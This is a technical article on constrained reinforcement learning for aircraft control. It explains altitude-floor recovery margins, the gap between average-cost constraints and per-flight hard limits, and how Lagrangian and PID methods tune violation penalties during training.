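# Constrained reinforcement learning for flight control: limits met on average and limits met on every flight

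## What a pilot's limit asks of a learned controller

Constrained reinforcement learning methods train a controller by trial and error while keeping some measured quantity, such as the time an aircraft spends below a minimum altitude, within a budget. Flight is a natural application because engineers can simulate aircraft cheaply and almost everything an aircraft does is subject to limits set beforehand. But the usual constraint fits those limits badly, because the budget applies to an average over many simulated flights, while a pilot who sets an altitude floor for a flight means it to hold on that flight.

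### Reinforcement learning in brief

In ordinary control engineering a designer writes the rule that turns measurements into commands, while in reinforcement learning the designer writes a score and a training program searches for a rule that scores well. The *state* describes the aircraft's altitude, airspeed and attitude at one moment, and the rates at which these are changing. The *action* is the command, which may be a control-surface deflection, a throttle setting, or a higher-level target such as a bank angle. After each action the *reward* function returns a number, which is high when the aircraft does what the task calls for. The *policy* is the learned rule from states to actions, now usually a neural network. An *episode* is one run from a starting condition to an end, which here means one flight. Training searches for the policy with the largest expected sum of rewards over an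 episode (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2026, *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*). "Expected" means averaged over everything random, including starting conditions, gusts and the policy's own choices if they are random. A discount factor, usually just under one, makes later rewards count for less than earlier ones.

An untrained policy issues nearly arbitrary commands and crashes often, so most training happens in simulation. *Autonomous fixed-wing interception using reinforcement learning* (2026), a typical case, trained a fixed-wing drone to chase down a moving target using proximal policy optimization (PPO), a popular algorithm that changes the policy in small steps. It adapted a simulator that had run more than a thousand quadcopters in parallel. Each episode began close to trim (steady, balanced flight) and ended when the drone reached its target or climbed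 above 1,000 m. The discount factor was raised from 0.99 to 0.999 to encourage longer-term planning. By the usual rule of thumb, this means the policy takes into account rewards about 1,000 time steps ahead instead of about 100.

The 1,000 m ceiling in that simulator is a crude limit, since crossing it ends the flight. At first, the episode also ended whenever the drone crossed a stall threshold. Many episodes ended this way, and the policy did not learn to avoid stalling. Ending a flight at the moment of failure apparently gave the policy too little information about what it should have done beforehand, and most of the limits a pilot cares about present the same difficulty.

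### Limits on commands and limits on states

Pilots work within several limits at once: an altitude floor and often a ceiling, a minimum and a maximum speed, a maximum bank angle, a maximum load factor (lift divided by weight, which the pilot feels as g), and sometimes a geofence, a boundary on the map that the aircraft must not cross. Some of these limits come from the airframe. Embry-Riddle's *Airplane Equations of Motion*, a chapter of the university's online textbook, describes the manoeuvring envelope in terms of limiting airspeeds and allowable load factors. Others come from procedure. The U.S. Navy's *Operational Navigation Flight Training Instruction* describes two aircraft recovering from 30-degree dives with a pull of 4 to 5 g, and the wingman must recover no lower than his cruise altitude, which is 1,000 ft above the leader's. His aircraft can fly below that floor, but nothing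 then assures its separation from the leader's.

A limit on commands is easy to enforce. Suppose the policy outputs a number u and the actuator accepts values from −1 to 1. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) describes the standard remedy, which is to clamp the command by sending the actuator max(−1, min(1, u)), or a smooth version such as tanh(u), so that it always receives an allowed value. A similar method can limit how fast a command changes. *Complex Aircraft Maneuvering using Reinforcement-Learning-Augmented Sliding Mode-Based Control* (2026), a simulation study that combines a learned policy with a conventional feedback controller, applies a safety filter to both the deflections of the control surfaces and their rates.

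A designer cannot clamp altitude, because the elevator affects it only indirectly. The elevator changes the pitch rate, which in turn changes the wing's angle to the air, the lift, the flight path and finally the altitude. To keep the state within a limit, the controller must therefore act in advance, and how far in advance depends on the rest of the state. Bank angle and load factor are intermediate cases. For example, if the policy's action is a target bank angle for a conventional autopilot to follow, a designer can clamp the target, although the aircraft may still overshoot it.

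Brunke, Greeff and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Learning in Robotics*, observe that practitioners typically treat input limits as hard, while state limits may be soft. That is a reasonable description of practice, but the distinction reflects which limits are easy to enforce more than which ones matter, since the limit that keeps an aircraft from hitting the ground is a state limit.

### An altitude floor, worked through

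Take an aircraft at 100 m/s (about 194 knots), descending at 10 degrees towards an altitude floor, and let the recovery be a wings-level pull-up at 1.5 g. In a pull-up the wing has to carry the weight and also bend the path upwards. Embry-Riddle gives the balance as

L = (1 + V²/(gR)) W = nW,

where L is lift, W weight, V speed, g the acceleration due to gravity, R the radius of the path and n the load factor. Solving for the radius gives R = V²/(g(n − 1)), which here is 10,000/(9.81 × 0.5), or about 2,040 m. An aircraft descending at angle θ on a circle of that radius still has R(1 − cos θ) to lose before it is level. For 10 degrees this comes to about 31 m.

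That assumes the pull-up starts at once. Until it does, the aircraft keeps descending at V sin θ, about 17 m/s, so a one-second delay increases the total height lost to 48 m.

| Speed | Descent angle | Pull-up | Height lost in levelling off | Height lost per second of delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 m/s | 10° | 1.5 g | 31 m | 17 m |
| 200 m/s | 10° | 1.5 g | 124 m | 35 m |
| 100 m/s | 30° | 1.5 g | 273 m | 50 m |
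| 100 m/s | 10° | 4 g | 5 m | 17 m |

(The formula holds speed constant and sets the full weight against the lift, which is exact only in level flight. At 10 degrees the error is about half a metre. At 30 degrees the formula overstates the loss by some 30 m, so it errs on the cautious side.)

Doubling the speed quadruples the height needed for the pull-up. Pulling harder reduces that height but not the height lost during a delay, so at 4 g the aircraft loses three times as much height in one second of hesitation as in the pull-up itself. Embry-Riddle's *Flight Maneuvers & Gusts* names aerodynamic capability and structural strength as the two limits on how hard an aircraft can pull.

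Real recovery calculations have the same form but more terms. A United States patent, *Aircraft ground collision avoidance and autorecovery systems device*, adds up the altitude lost while correcting any initial bank, reaching the recovery load factor, and levelling off at that constant load factor. The dive-recovery chart in the U.S. Navy's *NATOPS Performance Charts* assumes that load factor builds at 2 g per second to a sustained 4 g, so an aircraft starting from 1 g takes 1.5 seconds to reach it. Bank can matter even more. At 60 degrees of bank, a lift of 1.5 times the weight has a vertical component of only 0.75 times the weight, and the descent steepens until the wings roll towards level. According to *TSM Theory and Practice*, the U.S. Air Force developed its "time safety margin" for dives after test pilot David Cooley died in an unsuccessful dive recovery following an F-22A test point.

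At 40 m above its floor, the aircraft in the first example has broken no limit. If it pulls up immediately, it levels off with 9 m to spare. If it waits one second, it is still above the floor when it starts to pull up, but it goes about 8 m through the floor before it levels off. The aircraft can therefore keep satisfying the limit from only some of the states that satisfy it now. Hobbs and colleagues illustrate this with a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour, which has not yet hit the wall but can no longer avoid it.

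The *recoverable set* is the set of states from which some available sequence of commands keeps every limit from then on. Control theorists also call it control-invariant, viable or feasible. Schoellig, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *A Decade of Learning-Based Control*, a tutorial on the field, make it the central notion of safety, because a state can satisfy every constraint and still leave no way to avoid a later violation. For the pull-up with a delay of τ seconds, a descending aircraft can recover if

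height above the floor ≥ V²(1 − cos θ)/(g(n − 1)) + τV sin θ.

This inequality leaves out some recoverable states, since it considers a single manoeuvre at one load factor, and an aircraft that can pull 4 g can recover from lower down. It may also include states that are not recoverable, because the definition requires the aircraft to respect every limit. A 1.5 g pull-up raises the stalling speed by a factor of √1.5, or about 22 per cent, so an aircraft that is already slow may be able to stay above its floor only by stalling. The definition also requires the limits to hold from then on, so a glider in still air has no recoverable set for an altitude floor, because it will eventually descend through any floor.

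Timing makes the floor hard for a learned policy to respect. The pull-up in the example takes about 3.6 seconds, and the delay adds another second. By the time a simulator registers the aircraft below its floor, the policy may have issued the command responsible several seconds earlier, among others that all seemed harmless at the time. To respect the floor, the policy has to account, at least implicitly, for the edge of the recoverable set, which moves with speed, descent angle, bank and weight.

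### What "the limit is satisfied" can mean

*A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) lists seven common ways of writing a safety constraint. Brunke and colleagues distinguish three levels of safety, according to whether the controller encourages constraint satisfaction, achieves it with a given probability, or guarantees it. Four meanings are enough for a pilot's purposes. In these definitions, a *violation* is any moment at which the aircraft is beyond a limit, and *cost* is a number, separate from reward, that records violations at each time step.

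- The average cost per flight, over many flights, stays within a budget; the constrained Markov decision process, the standard formulation in this field, uses this meaning.
- At least a stated share of flights, say 99 in 100, stay inside the limit from beginning to end.
- At every time step the aircraft is inside the limit with probability one, given the assumed probabilities of gusts, sensor noise and starting conditions.
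- The aircraft stays inside the limit under every combination of disturbances within a stated range, including the worst one and however improbable it is.

These are different claims, and a controller can meet one while failing another. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), who train policies for a humanoid robot and a small drone in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, point out that bounding the probability of leaving the safe set during an episode is not equivalent to bounding expected cost. Brunke and colleagues instead apply the probability to each time step separately. At ten steps a second, a ten-minute flight has 6,000 steps, so a 99.9 per cent assurance at each step allows an average of six violating steps per flight. That assurance would hold if one flight in a thousand were spent wholly below the floor, or if every flight dipped briefly below it.

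Requiring the limit to hold with probability one is stricter, but it depends on the probability model. If the model draws gusts from a bell curve, a gust of any size has some tiny chance of occurring, so no controller could hold an altitude floor with probability one. The worst-case version drops the probabilities and needs only the range of possible gusts.

A pilot who sets an altitude floor means roughly that the aircraft must stay above it throughout this flight, whatever the air does, within the conditions the aircraft should be flying in. Kushwaha and colleagues likewise place a drone's altitude corridor among the constraints that must hold at every time step. A *hard constraint* allows no violation at any time on any flight, within stated assumptions about the aircraft and its disturbances. Not every cockpit limit is a hard constraint. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using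 Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) reserves hard constraints for cases where one violation is catastrophic, such as attitude limits in aerospace, and accepts soft ones where the system can recover, such as after a minor velocity overshoot.

The guarantee depends heavily on the last clause of that definition. Brunke and colleagues say that safety guarantees can only come from the assumptions and structure in the problem's formal statement, and Hobbs and colleagues warn that guarantees fail when the real system departs significantly from its model. In the earlier pull-up, a steady downdraught of 5 m/s would carry the aircraft a further 23 m down over the 4.6 seconds of delay and manoeuvre, and leave it level relative to the air but still sinking relative to the ground. If an engineer had left downdraughts out of the stated range, the proof would still be valid, but the aircraft would be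 below its floor. Widening the range would fix this, but it would also thicken the layer of air above the floor that the aircraft must not enter in a descent. Schoellig and colleagues concede that strict satisfaction may be infeasible or excessively conservative once uncertainty is large.

Reinforcement learning does not itself provide this kind of guarantee. In their comparison of methods, Schoellig and colleagues list the guarantees of model-free reinforcement learning, which learns without a model of the aircraft's dynamics, as "none intrinsic". Engineers can add a *run-time filter*, a separate component that checks each command in flight and changes those that would take the aircraft out of the recoverable set. The F-16's automatic ground-collision avoidance system does this for human pilots. Hobbs and colleagues describe how, in May 2016, it rolled a student's aircraft level and pulled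 it out of a dive less than 3,000 ft above the ground, after the student had passed out in a turn at nearly 9 g.

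## The constrained Markov decision process and what an average allows

Before adding a run-time filter, engineers usually build a limit into training through a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), where the goal is to maximize average reward while keeping average cost within a set bound. This is weaker than the pilot's requirement that every flight meet the limit, although in some special cases it comes close.

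### The formulation

A Markov decision process is the standard model behind reinforcement learning. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions and, for each state and action, a reward and the probabilities of the possible next states. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, and not on how the aircraft got there. The constrained version adds a cost and a budget. Berducci and Grosu (2022), in *Safe Policy Improvement in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, use nearly the following notation, to which Wachi and colleagues add an explicit starting distribution:

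- S is the set of states and A the set of actions.
- P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′.
- r(s, a) is the reward and c(s, a) the cost at one time step.
- γ is the discount factor, between 0 and 1.
- ρ is the probability distribution of starting states.
- d is the budget.

The problem is to find the policy π that solves

maximize E[ Σₜ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ) ]  subject to  E[ Σₜ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ) ] ≤ d.

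The sums run over the time steps t of one flight. The expectation E averages over the starting state drawn from ρ, the chance events in P, and any random choices by the policy. An aircraft with several limits has a separate cost and budget for each.

For an altitude floor, the simplest cost is 1 at every step below the floor and 0 at every other step. Without discounting (γ = 1), the expected cost is the average number of steps per flight below the floor. Berducci and Grosu use the same 0/1 cost but end the episode at the first violation, so each episode contains at most one. Their expected cost is therefore the probability of a violation, discounted according to when it happens, and a designer can read the budget as a tolerable failure rate. They also like that the user only has to be able to detect a violation. However, the drone that failed to learn about stalling because each stall ended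 its flight suggests that ending episodes at a violation can hinder learning.

Wachi and colleagues say the CMDP is popular because its constraint resembles its objective. Both are expected discounted sums, so the same methods can estimate either one. Adding any fixed multiple of the cost to the reward also gives another reward, and Lagrangian training methods rely on this.

### Occupancy measures and the linear program

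When the states and actions are finite in number, the CMDP has an exact solution, and its form explains a good deal about what the constraint permits. For a given policy, let x(s, a) be the expected discounted number of times that a flight visits state s and takes action a there:

x(s, a) = Σₜ γᵗ Pr(sₜ = s, aₜ = a).

These numbers make up the policy's *occupancy measure*. The expected reward is the sum of x(s, a) r(s, a) over all states and actions, and the expected cost is the sum of x(s, a) c(s, a). Both are linear in x, even though they depend on the policy in a complicated way.

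Not every table of numbers is a possible occupancy measure, because visits have to come from somewhere. The visits to a state must equal the flights that start there plus the discounted arrivals from other states. With this condition the CMDP becomes a linear program, which the online notes *Linear programming formulation* give in an equivalent form:

maximize Σ x(s, a) r(s, a)

subject to

Σₐ x(s, a) = ρ(s) + γ Σ x(s′, a′) P(s | s′, a′) for every state s,

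Σ x(s, a) c(s, a) ≤ d, and x(s, a) ≥ 0.

The policy obtained from the solution takes action a in state s with probability x(s, a) divided by the sum of x over all actions in that state. The blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) proves that any policy, including one that remembers the whole flight, has the same occupancy measure as some policy that depends only on the current state, so considering only policies of this second kind does not worsen the best achievable result.

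Standard software solves linear programs efficiently, but an aircraft's state is continuous. Dividing altitude, speed, descent angle and bank into 50 values each already gives 6.25 million states. Researchers in flight control therefore train neural networks to solve the same problem approximately.

The linear program also shows why the best policy may have to choose at random. Suppose a drone can deliver a package by a direct route, which earns a reward of 100 and takes it below its floor for four seconds, or by a detour, which earns 60 and never takes it below. The budget allows an average of one second below the floor per flight. If the drone takes the direct route on a fraction q of flights, the problem is to maximize 100q + 60(1 − q) subject to 4q ≤ 1. The solution is q = 1/4, which gives an average reward of 70. Always taking the detour earns only 60, and always taking the direct route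 uses four times the budget. Under the optimal policy, about three quarters of flights stay above the floor and the rest spend four seconds below it, so no single flight spends exactly one second below.

The possible occupancy measures form a many-sided solid whose corners are deterministic policies, which always take the same action in the same state. A linear objective has a maximum at a corner, so an ordinary Markov decision process always has a deterministic optimum. The budget cuts through the solid, and the new corners along the cut are mixtures of deterministic policies. According to *Constrained discounted dynamic programming* (1996), the number of constraints limits how much some optimal policies randomize along any one trajectory, so a single constraint requires little randomization.

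Designers may still want a policy with no randomness. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* notes that random choice is hard to justify in engineering applications such as autonomous driving, where people expect an explanation of why the system acted as it did. But requiring a deterministic policy can reduce the value achieved by as much as the whole difference between the best policy and the worst. Deciding whether any deterministic policy meets the constraints is also NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm does it efficiently in every large case.

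### What the average hides

Now suppose the cost is the undiscounted number of seconds a flight spends below its floor, and the budget is one second. The following three policies all use exactly this budget.

| Behaviour over 100 flights | Average time below the floor | Flights that violate the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Every flight dips below for 1 second | 1 s | 100 |
| 90 flights are clean and 10 spend 10 seconds below | 1 s | 10 |
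| 99 flights are clean and one spends 100 seconds below | 1 s | 1 |

If the policies earn the same reward, the CMDP does not favour one over another. Most pilots would have a preference, since a one-second dip may be a brief overshoot in a gust, while 100 seconds below the floor is a different kind of event. A 0/1 cost treats one metre below the floor the same as 100 metres, so a cost that grows with depth would help to separate the two events. But a shallow violation on many flights could then have the same average cost as a deep one on a few.

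The second row could result from differences in starting state rather than bad luck. Perhaps the 90 clean flights start high and level, and the other ten start low and already descending. The easy starts add nothing to the average, so flights from hard starts can exceed the budget individually while the average stays within it. The designer of the simulator chooses the mixture of starts, so compliance depends partly on that choice. If hard starts rise from 10 per cent to 20, the average doubles to two seconds and the same policy is over budget, although the aircraft behaves as before from every starting state. Adding easy starts would bring the policy back within budget.

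*Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* reduces this effect to two states, left and right. A controller that starts on the right stays there and scores +1 for safety. On the left it can stay, scoring nothing, or cross to the right, which earns a reward of 1 but scores −1 for safety. Only the first step counts, and the average safety score must be at least zero. If every start is on the left, the controller may never cross. If a quarter of starts are on the right, it may cross on up to a third of its left starts, because 0.75 × (−1/3) + 0.25 × 1 = 0. The same policy averages −1/3 over the left starts alone, which would break the constraint if every start were on the left. The optimal policy therefore depends on the starting distribution, whereas an ordinary Markov decision process has a policy that is optimal from every start.

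Discounting gives little weight to violations late in a flight. With γ = 0.99 and ten steps a second, a violation 60 seconds into the flight has weight 0.99⁶⁰⁰, or about 0.0024. If a policy keeps the aircraft above the floor for the first minute and below it for the rest of the flight, the total discounted cost is at most 0.0024/(1 − 0.99), or about 0.24, which is a quarter of the cost of a single violating step at the start.

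Using a γ of 0.999, as the fixed-wing interception study did, raises the weight at 60 seconds to about 0.55. But the weight falls to 0.0025 again by ten minutes, so the same problem occurs later in the flight.

A better remedy is to discount the cost differently from the reward, or not at all. Wachi and colleagues give the cost its own discount factor, and Mestres and colleagues allow a factor of exactly one for flights of finite length. However, an occupancy measure is defined for one discount factor, so the simple linear program above no longer covers both sums. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* cites a result by Feinberg (2000) that even deciding whether a feasible policy exists becomes NP-hard when there are many constraints, each with its own discount factor. These drawbacks seem minor for flight-control researchers, who are not solving the linear program anyway, and there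 is little reason to discount the cost of crossing an altitude floor merely because the reward needs discounting.

### Zero budgets and Markov's inequality

An expected constraint can express a pilot's limit if the cost is never negative and the budget is exactly zero. A quantity that is never negative can average zero only if it is zero with probability one. The constraint E[ Σₜ c(sₜ, aₜ) ] ≤ 0 therefore means that, with probability one under the assumed gusts and starting conditions, no flight contains a violation.

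In *FISAR*, Sun, Kim and How (2020) use this equivalence to turn a constraint on every time step into a cumulative one. They set the cost to 1 at each violating step and require the undiscounted sum over a finite flight to be at most zero. A positive discount factor below one gives the same result, because every step still has some weight. Sun and colleagues regard the cumulative form as more general, since it also covers tasks that can tolerate some violations even if no one can say in advance when they should occur. For example, a video-game player may be able to survive a certain number of attacks.

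With a small positive budget there is still a useful guarantee. Let N be the number of violating steps in a flight. By Markov's inequality, the probability that a non-negative quantity reaches a given level is at most its average divided by that level, so

Pr(N ≥ 1) ≤ E[N] ≤ d.

A budget of 0.01 violating steps per flight therefore ensures that at most one flight in 100 violates the limit. Wachi and colleagues derive the same bound by adding the probabilities of violation at each step, and describe the expected number of violating steps as a conservative approximation of the probability that a flight violates the limit.

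How conservative it is depends on how long violations last. If a flight that goes below the floor typically stays there for five seconds, or 50 steps, then an average of 0.01 steps allows only one such flight in 5,000. The designer wanted a limit of one in 100, so the constraint is 50 times as strict as intended. With a budget of one second, or ten steps, the inequality only limits the probability of a violation to at most ten, which is true of any probability. It still limits long violations, since at most one flight in 100 can spend 100 seconds or more below the floor. The last row of the table above reaches that bound exactly.

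Berducci and Grosu's convention of ending the flight at its first violation makes the average of N equal to the probability of a violation, because N is then either 0 or 1. This holds only without discounting. With γ = 0.99, a policy that went below its floor 60 seconds into every flight would have a discounted failure probability of 0.0024 and would meet a budget of 0.01.

The true expected cost is unknown, so a training algorithm estimates it from a batch of simulated flights. Under the earlier policy, which sends one flight in 100 below the floor for 100 seconds, a batch of 50 flights has about a 61 per cent chance of containing no such flight, and the estimated cost is then zero. If the batch contains one, the estimate is two seconds, or twice the budget. The estimate is therefore usually zero and sometimes far over budget, although the policy has not changed. Rarer violations are harder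 to detect. If one flight in 1,000 violates the limit, even a batch of 1,000 has a 37 per cent chance of containing no violation, so an average of zero over those flights does not show that the next flight will meet the limit.

Mestres and colleagues work out how much such errors matter for their own training method. They show that, with high probability, the true cost exceeds the budget by at most a margin that reflects two kinds of error. Sampling error shrinks as the number of flights grows. Bias, a systematic error that algorithms such as PPO accept in return for steadier estimates, does not. To keep the sampling error of the cost estimate below ε at one policy update, except with probability δ, their theorem asks for at least

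2B² ln(4/δ) / ε²

simulated flights, where B is the largest value that the estimate from one flight can take. Suppose the cost is 1 for a flight with any violation and 0 otherwise, so that B = 1, and suppose the designer wants an error below 0.01 throughout 1,000 updates with 99 per cent confidence. That means δ = 0.00001, and about 258,000 flights for every update. A second condition, on the accuracy of the direction in which training adjusts the policy, grows with the number of parameters in the neural network and will often ask for more. These are worst-case figures, and Mestres and colleagues acknowledge that their own experiments do not meet all the assumptions of the theory.

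They also point out that a designer can tighten the constraint by the size of the margin, for example training to a budget of half a second to be confident of meeting a budget of one second. This is sensible when the budget is positive but impossible when it is zero, because the tightened budget would be negative and no policy has a negative number of violations. A budget of zero, the only one that expresses a hard constraint exactly, therefore leaves no room for estimation error.

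### Haviv's example

A limit on an average can lead to odd decisions during a flight, even when the probabilities are known exactly. The standard example, from Haviv's *On constrained Markov decision processes* (1996), concerns the long-run frequency of violations, without discounting, and is easy to adapt to an aircraft.

Half of all flights run into a storm, and in the storm the aircraft spends 20 per cent of its time below the floor whatever the policy does. The other half reach calm air, where the policy can take a slow route that earns a reward of 10 per step and keeps violations rare, or a fast route that earns 20 per step but puts the aircraft below the floor 10 per cent of the time. The constraint limits the expected frequency of violations to 12.5 per cent.

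Before departure, the expected frequency under the fast route is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.15, which is over the limit of 0.125. The optimal policy therefore takes the slow route. An aircraft in calm air gives up half its reward because of a storm it has already missed, even though its expected frequency on the fast route would be 0.1, which is within the limit.

This breaks Bellman's principle, which most methods for sequential decisions rely on. Under the principle, the rest of an optimal plan is optimal from any state the plan reaches. In Haviv's example, a planner who started afresh in calm air with the same constraint would choose differently, because what the constraint allows in a state depends on branches that can no longer happen.

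Chong, Miller and Adaska (2011), in *On Bellman's principle with inequality constraints*, reply that the plan does remain optimal, but for a problem with an altered limit. By the time the aircraft reaches calm air, the plan has already committed part of its allowance to the storm, and only the rest is available. If a plan reaches a state with probability p, and the average frequency of violations on all the other branches is f, then their result amounts to a limit in that state of

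d + (d − f)(1 − p)/p.

In Haviv's example, the remaining allowance is 0.125 + (0.125 − 0.2) × 1 = 0.05. This remainder is called "residual slackness". The storm uses up 0.075 of the allowance, so the fast route, at 0.1, no longer fits.

The reply is mathematically correct. When a limit applies to a total across flights, such as a fleet's yearly noise allowance over a town, it describes ordinary budgeting. For an altitude floor, though, it restates the complaint, because the minimum altitude on one flight does not depend on what might have happened on another.

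The adjustment also works in the other direction, as Chong and colleagues show with an example they call "squander or save". A person may win a lottery, and afterwards decides how freely to spend. The constraint limits the overall chance of going broke to 0.3. Chow and Pavone (2015), in *A Time Consistent Formulation of Risk Constrained Stochastic Optimal Control*, use a version with these numbers:

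| Outcome | Decision | Satisfaction | Chance of going broke |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win (probability 0.1) | Squander | 50 | 1 |
| Win (probability 0.1) | Save | 30 | 0.05 |
| Lose (probability 0.9) | Squander | 20 | 0.4 |
| Lose (probability 0.9) | Save | 10 | 0.2 |

A person who saves after losing and squanders after winning goes broke with probability 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.28, which is within the limit of 0.3. The constraint thus permits certain ruin after a win, only because a win is unlikely. By the formula above, the limit after a win is 0.3 + (0.3 − 0.2) × 9 = 1.2, which has no effect because no probability exceeds one.

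The flight with 100 seconds below its floor is another example of this effect. If 99 flights in 100 never go below the floor and the budget is one second, the formula allows the remaining branch 1 + 1 × 99 = 100 seconds. The constraint is therefore loosest in the unlikely branch, which in flight is often where a limit matters most, such as an encounter with severe wind shear or a sensor failure.

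Haviv proposes replacing the average with a *sample-path constraint*, which requires the frequency of violations on each flight to stay within the limit with probability one. This rules out exceeding the limit after good luck, and what a flight may do no longer depends on other flights. In Haviv's own example, however, no policy satisfies this constraint, because half the flights enter the storm and exceed the limit there whatever the policy does.

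Chong and colleagues conclude that a constraint should apply only to the consequences of decisions. In the example, they would constrain the two calm-air routes and leave the storm out, because the choice of route does not affect whether the aircraft meets one. The policy may then take the fast route. This is close to the idea of a recoverable set, since no controller can be held to a limit from a state in which every available command leads to a violation. It is hard, however, to decide what counts as outside anyone's control. Although the policy has no influence over the storm, the operator chose to send the aircraft out in that weather, and a pilot would be unlikely to accept that the floor no longer applied.

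Chow and Pavone keep the limit on average cost but remove the inconsistency. Their method adds the remaining budget, which they call the "risk-to-go", to the state, so the policy depends on both the aircraft's situation and how much cost it may still incur. At each step the policy chooses an action and assigns a budget to every state that might come next. The cost of the present step plus the average of those assigned budgets must not exceed the current budget. The method also allows other measures of risk in place of the average. Bellman's principle holds again with the enlarged state, so a planner who starts afresh partway through, with the budget assigned to that point, has no reason to change the plan.

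The repair works, but it is narrower than the paper's example suggests. In the lottery problem, squandering after a win and saving after a loss gives an average satisfaction of 0.1 × 50 + 0.9 × 10 = 14. This is better than the policy the paper reports as optimal, saving in both cases, which gives 0.1 × 30 + 0.9 × 10 = 12. It also satisfies the paper's rule, because a budget of 1 after a win and 0.2 after a loss average 0.28. The method makes a plan consistent from one moment to the next, but the plan can still give nearly all of its budget to an unlikely branch. An aircraft following such a plan could enter the one bad flight in 100 with an allowance of 100 seconds below the floor, and use all of it without departing from the plan.

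## How Lagrangian methods and constrained policy optimization train a policy

Since an aircraft has too many states for the linear program, researchers train a neural network in small steps on batches of simulated flights, usually in one of two ways. Lagrangian methods penalize the policy for each unit of cost and keep adjusting the size of the penalty. Constrained policy optimization (CPO) instead restricts each change to the policy so that the estimated cost stays within the limit. Both aim to meet the same constraint on average cost, but in practice they meet it only approximately.

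### A price on violations

The obvious approach is to subtract a fixed multiple of the cost from the reward and train as usual. This works if the multiple is right, but the usable range can be narrow. In *Constrained Policy Optimization*, Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017) rewarded a simulated four-legged robot for running in a circle wider than its permitted zone. With a penalty of 1 per unit of cost, the robot incurred very high costs. With a penalty of 5, it kept costs low but never learned to earn any reward.

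A Lagrangian method searches for the multiple during training. The multiple, λ, is the *Lagrange multiplier*, and it acts as a price per unit of cost. Each round of training has four steps:

1. Fly a batch of simulated flights with the current policy.
2. Estimate the average reward and the average cost from the batch.
3. Update the policy to increase reward minus λ times cost, using an ordinary algorithm such as PPO.
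4. Set λ to max(0, λ + η(cost − d)), where d is the budget and η is a small step size.

The Lagrange multiplier rises while the cost is above its limit and falls while the cost is below it. Taking the maximum with zero keeps the multiplier from becoming negative, which would reward violations.

Take a budget of d = 1, a step size of η = 0.1, a starting price of zero, and five batches with these (invented) average costs:

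| Round | Average cost | Cost minus budget | λ after the update |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 4 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 3 | 2 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 0 | −1 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 0 | −1 | 0.4 |

By round 3 the cost has reached the budget, but λ is still at its peak because it is a running total of past excess and nothing has yet reduced it. The high λ pushes the cost down to zero, and the aircraft gives up reward to stay further from its floor than the budget requires. λ then starts to fall. After round 5 it is back to 0.4, its value just before a batch with a cost of 3, so the cost may well climb again.

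Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, recognised this rule as *integral control*, in which a controller responds only to accumulated error. An autopilot that set pitch this way, using only accumulated altitude error, would overshoot its target altitude. In their plots, the multiplier lags the cost by a quarter of a cycle, which is typical of a badly tuned integral controller. The underlying equations resemble those of a weight on a damped spring, which can swing past its resting point several times before settling there.

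Some of the lag is deliberate, because proofs that the method converges have relied on the multiplier changing more slowly than the policy. Stooke and colleagues point out that many iterations of the policy may therefore violate the constraint before the multiplier takes full effect. Those violations do no damage in a simulator, but the oscillation still matters to a pilot because training has to stop somewhere in the cycle, and the final policy may be one that violates the constraint.

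The right value of the multiplier λ depends on the units of reward. Multiplying every reward by ten leaves the best policy unchanged but makes the λ it needs ten times larger. Stooke and colleagues correct for this by comparing the sizes of the reward and cost gradients with respect to the network's parameters. With this correction, learning on a simple navigation task looked nearly the same across a hundredfold range of reward scales. They also divide the combined objective by 1 + λ, so that a large λ does not produce very large updates. At λ = 99, reward then has a weight of 1 per cent.

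### Faster multipliers

The simplest way to reduce the lag is to increase the step size η. Stooke and colleagues tried a wide range of step sizes in Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks in which robots travel to goals and incur cost when they touch hazards. Larger step sizes made the oscillations smaller and faster and eventually removed them, but the robots also earned less reward. The multiplier reacted to the noise in each batch and swung between its extremes, so for much of the time the policy was learning only to reduce cost or only to increase reward.

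Their remedy borrows the PID rule (proportional, integral, derivative) that engineers use in autopilots and thermostats:

λ = max(0, K_P (J − d) + K_I I + K_D max(0, J − J_prev)).

J is the latest average cost, J_prev is the one before it, and I is the running total of J − d, which cannot go below zero. Each K sets the strength of its term. The proportional term responds to the present excess. The derivative term responds to a rising cost, possibly before the cost reaches the budget, and is zero while the cost is falling. Setting K_P and K_D to zero recovers the original rule.

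With K_I = 0.1, K_P = 0.2 and no derivative term, the costs in the table would give prices of 1.2, 1.0, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. The price is now highest when the violations are worst, and it is already falling by round 2. (The costs would really change too, since the policy would be responding to different prices.)

Stooke and colleagues found oscillation or overshoot in most Safety Gym tasks under the original rule. Adding the proportional term damped both in the four tasks they studied closely and reduced the total excess cost over training for most values of K_I. With it, they also reached combinations of high reward and low cost that the original rule did not reach at any setting. They present these gains as curves rather than percentages. Their budgets ranged from 25 to 200 units per episode, so even a run that met its budget could include many contacts with hazards.

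*Augmented Lagrangian* methods reach a similar result by changing the objective. Cheng, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *How Does the Lagrangian Guide Safe Reinforcement Learning through Diffusion Models?*, replace the usual penalty with

( [λ + ρ(Q − d)]₊² − λ² ) / (2ρ),

where Q is the predicted cost of an action, ρ sets the strength of the extra term, and [ ]₊ means that negative values become zero. The slope of this expression with respect to cost is [λ + ρ(Q − d)]₊, which is the price that the policy actually faces. If λ is 0.4, ρ is 0.2 and the predicted cost is 2 over budget, that price is 0.8. It rises immediately with the excess, much as it does under proportional control, and Stooke and colleagues note the same similarity.

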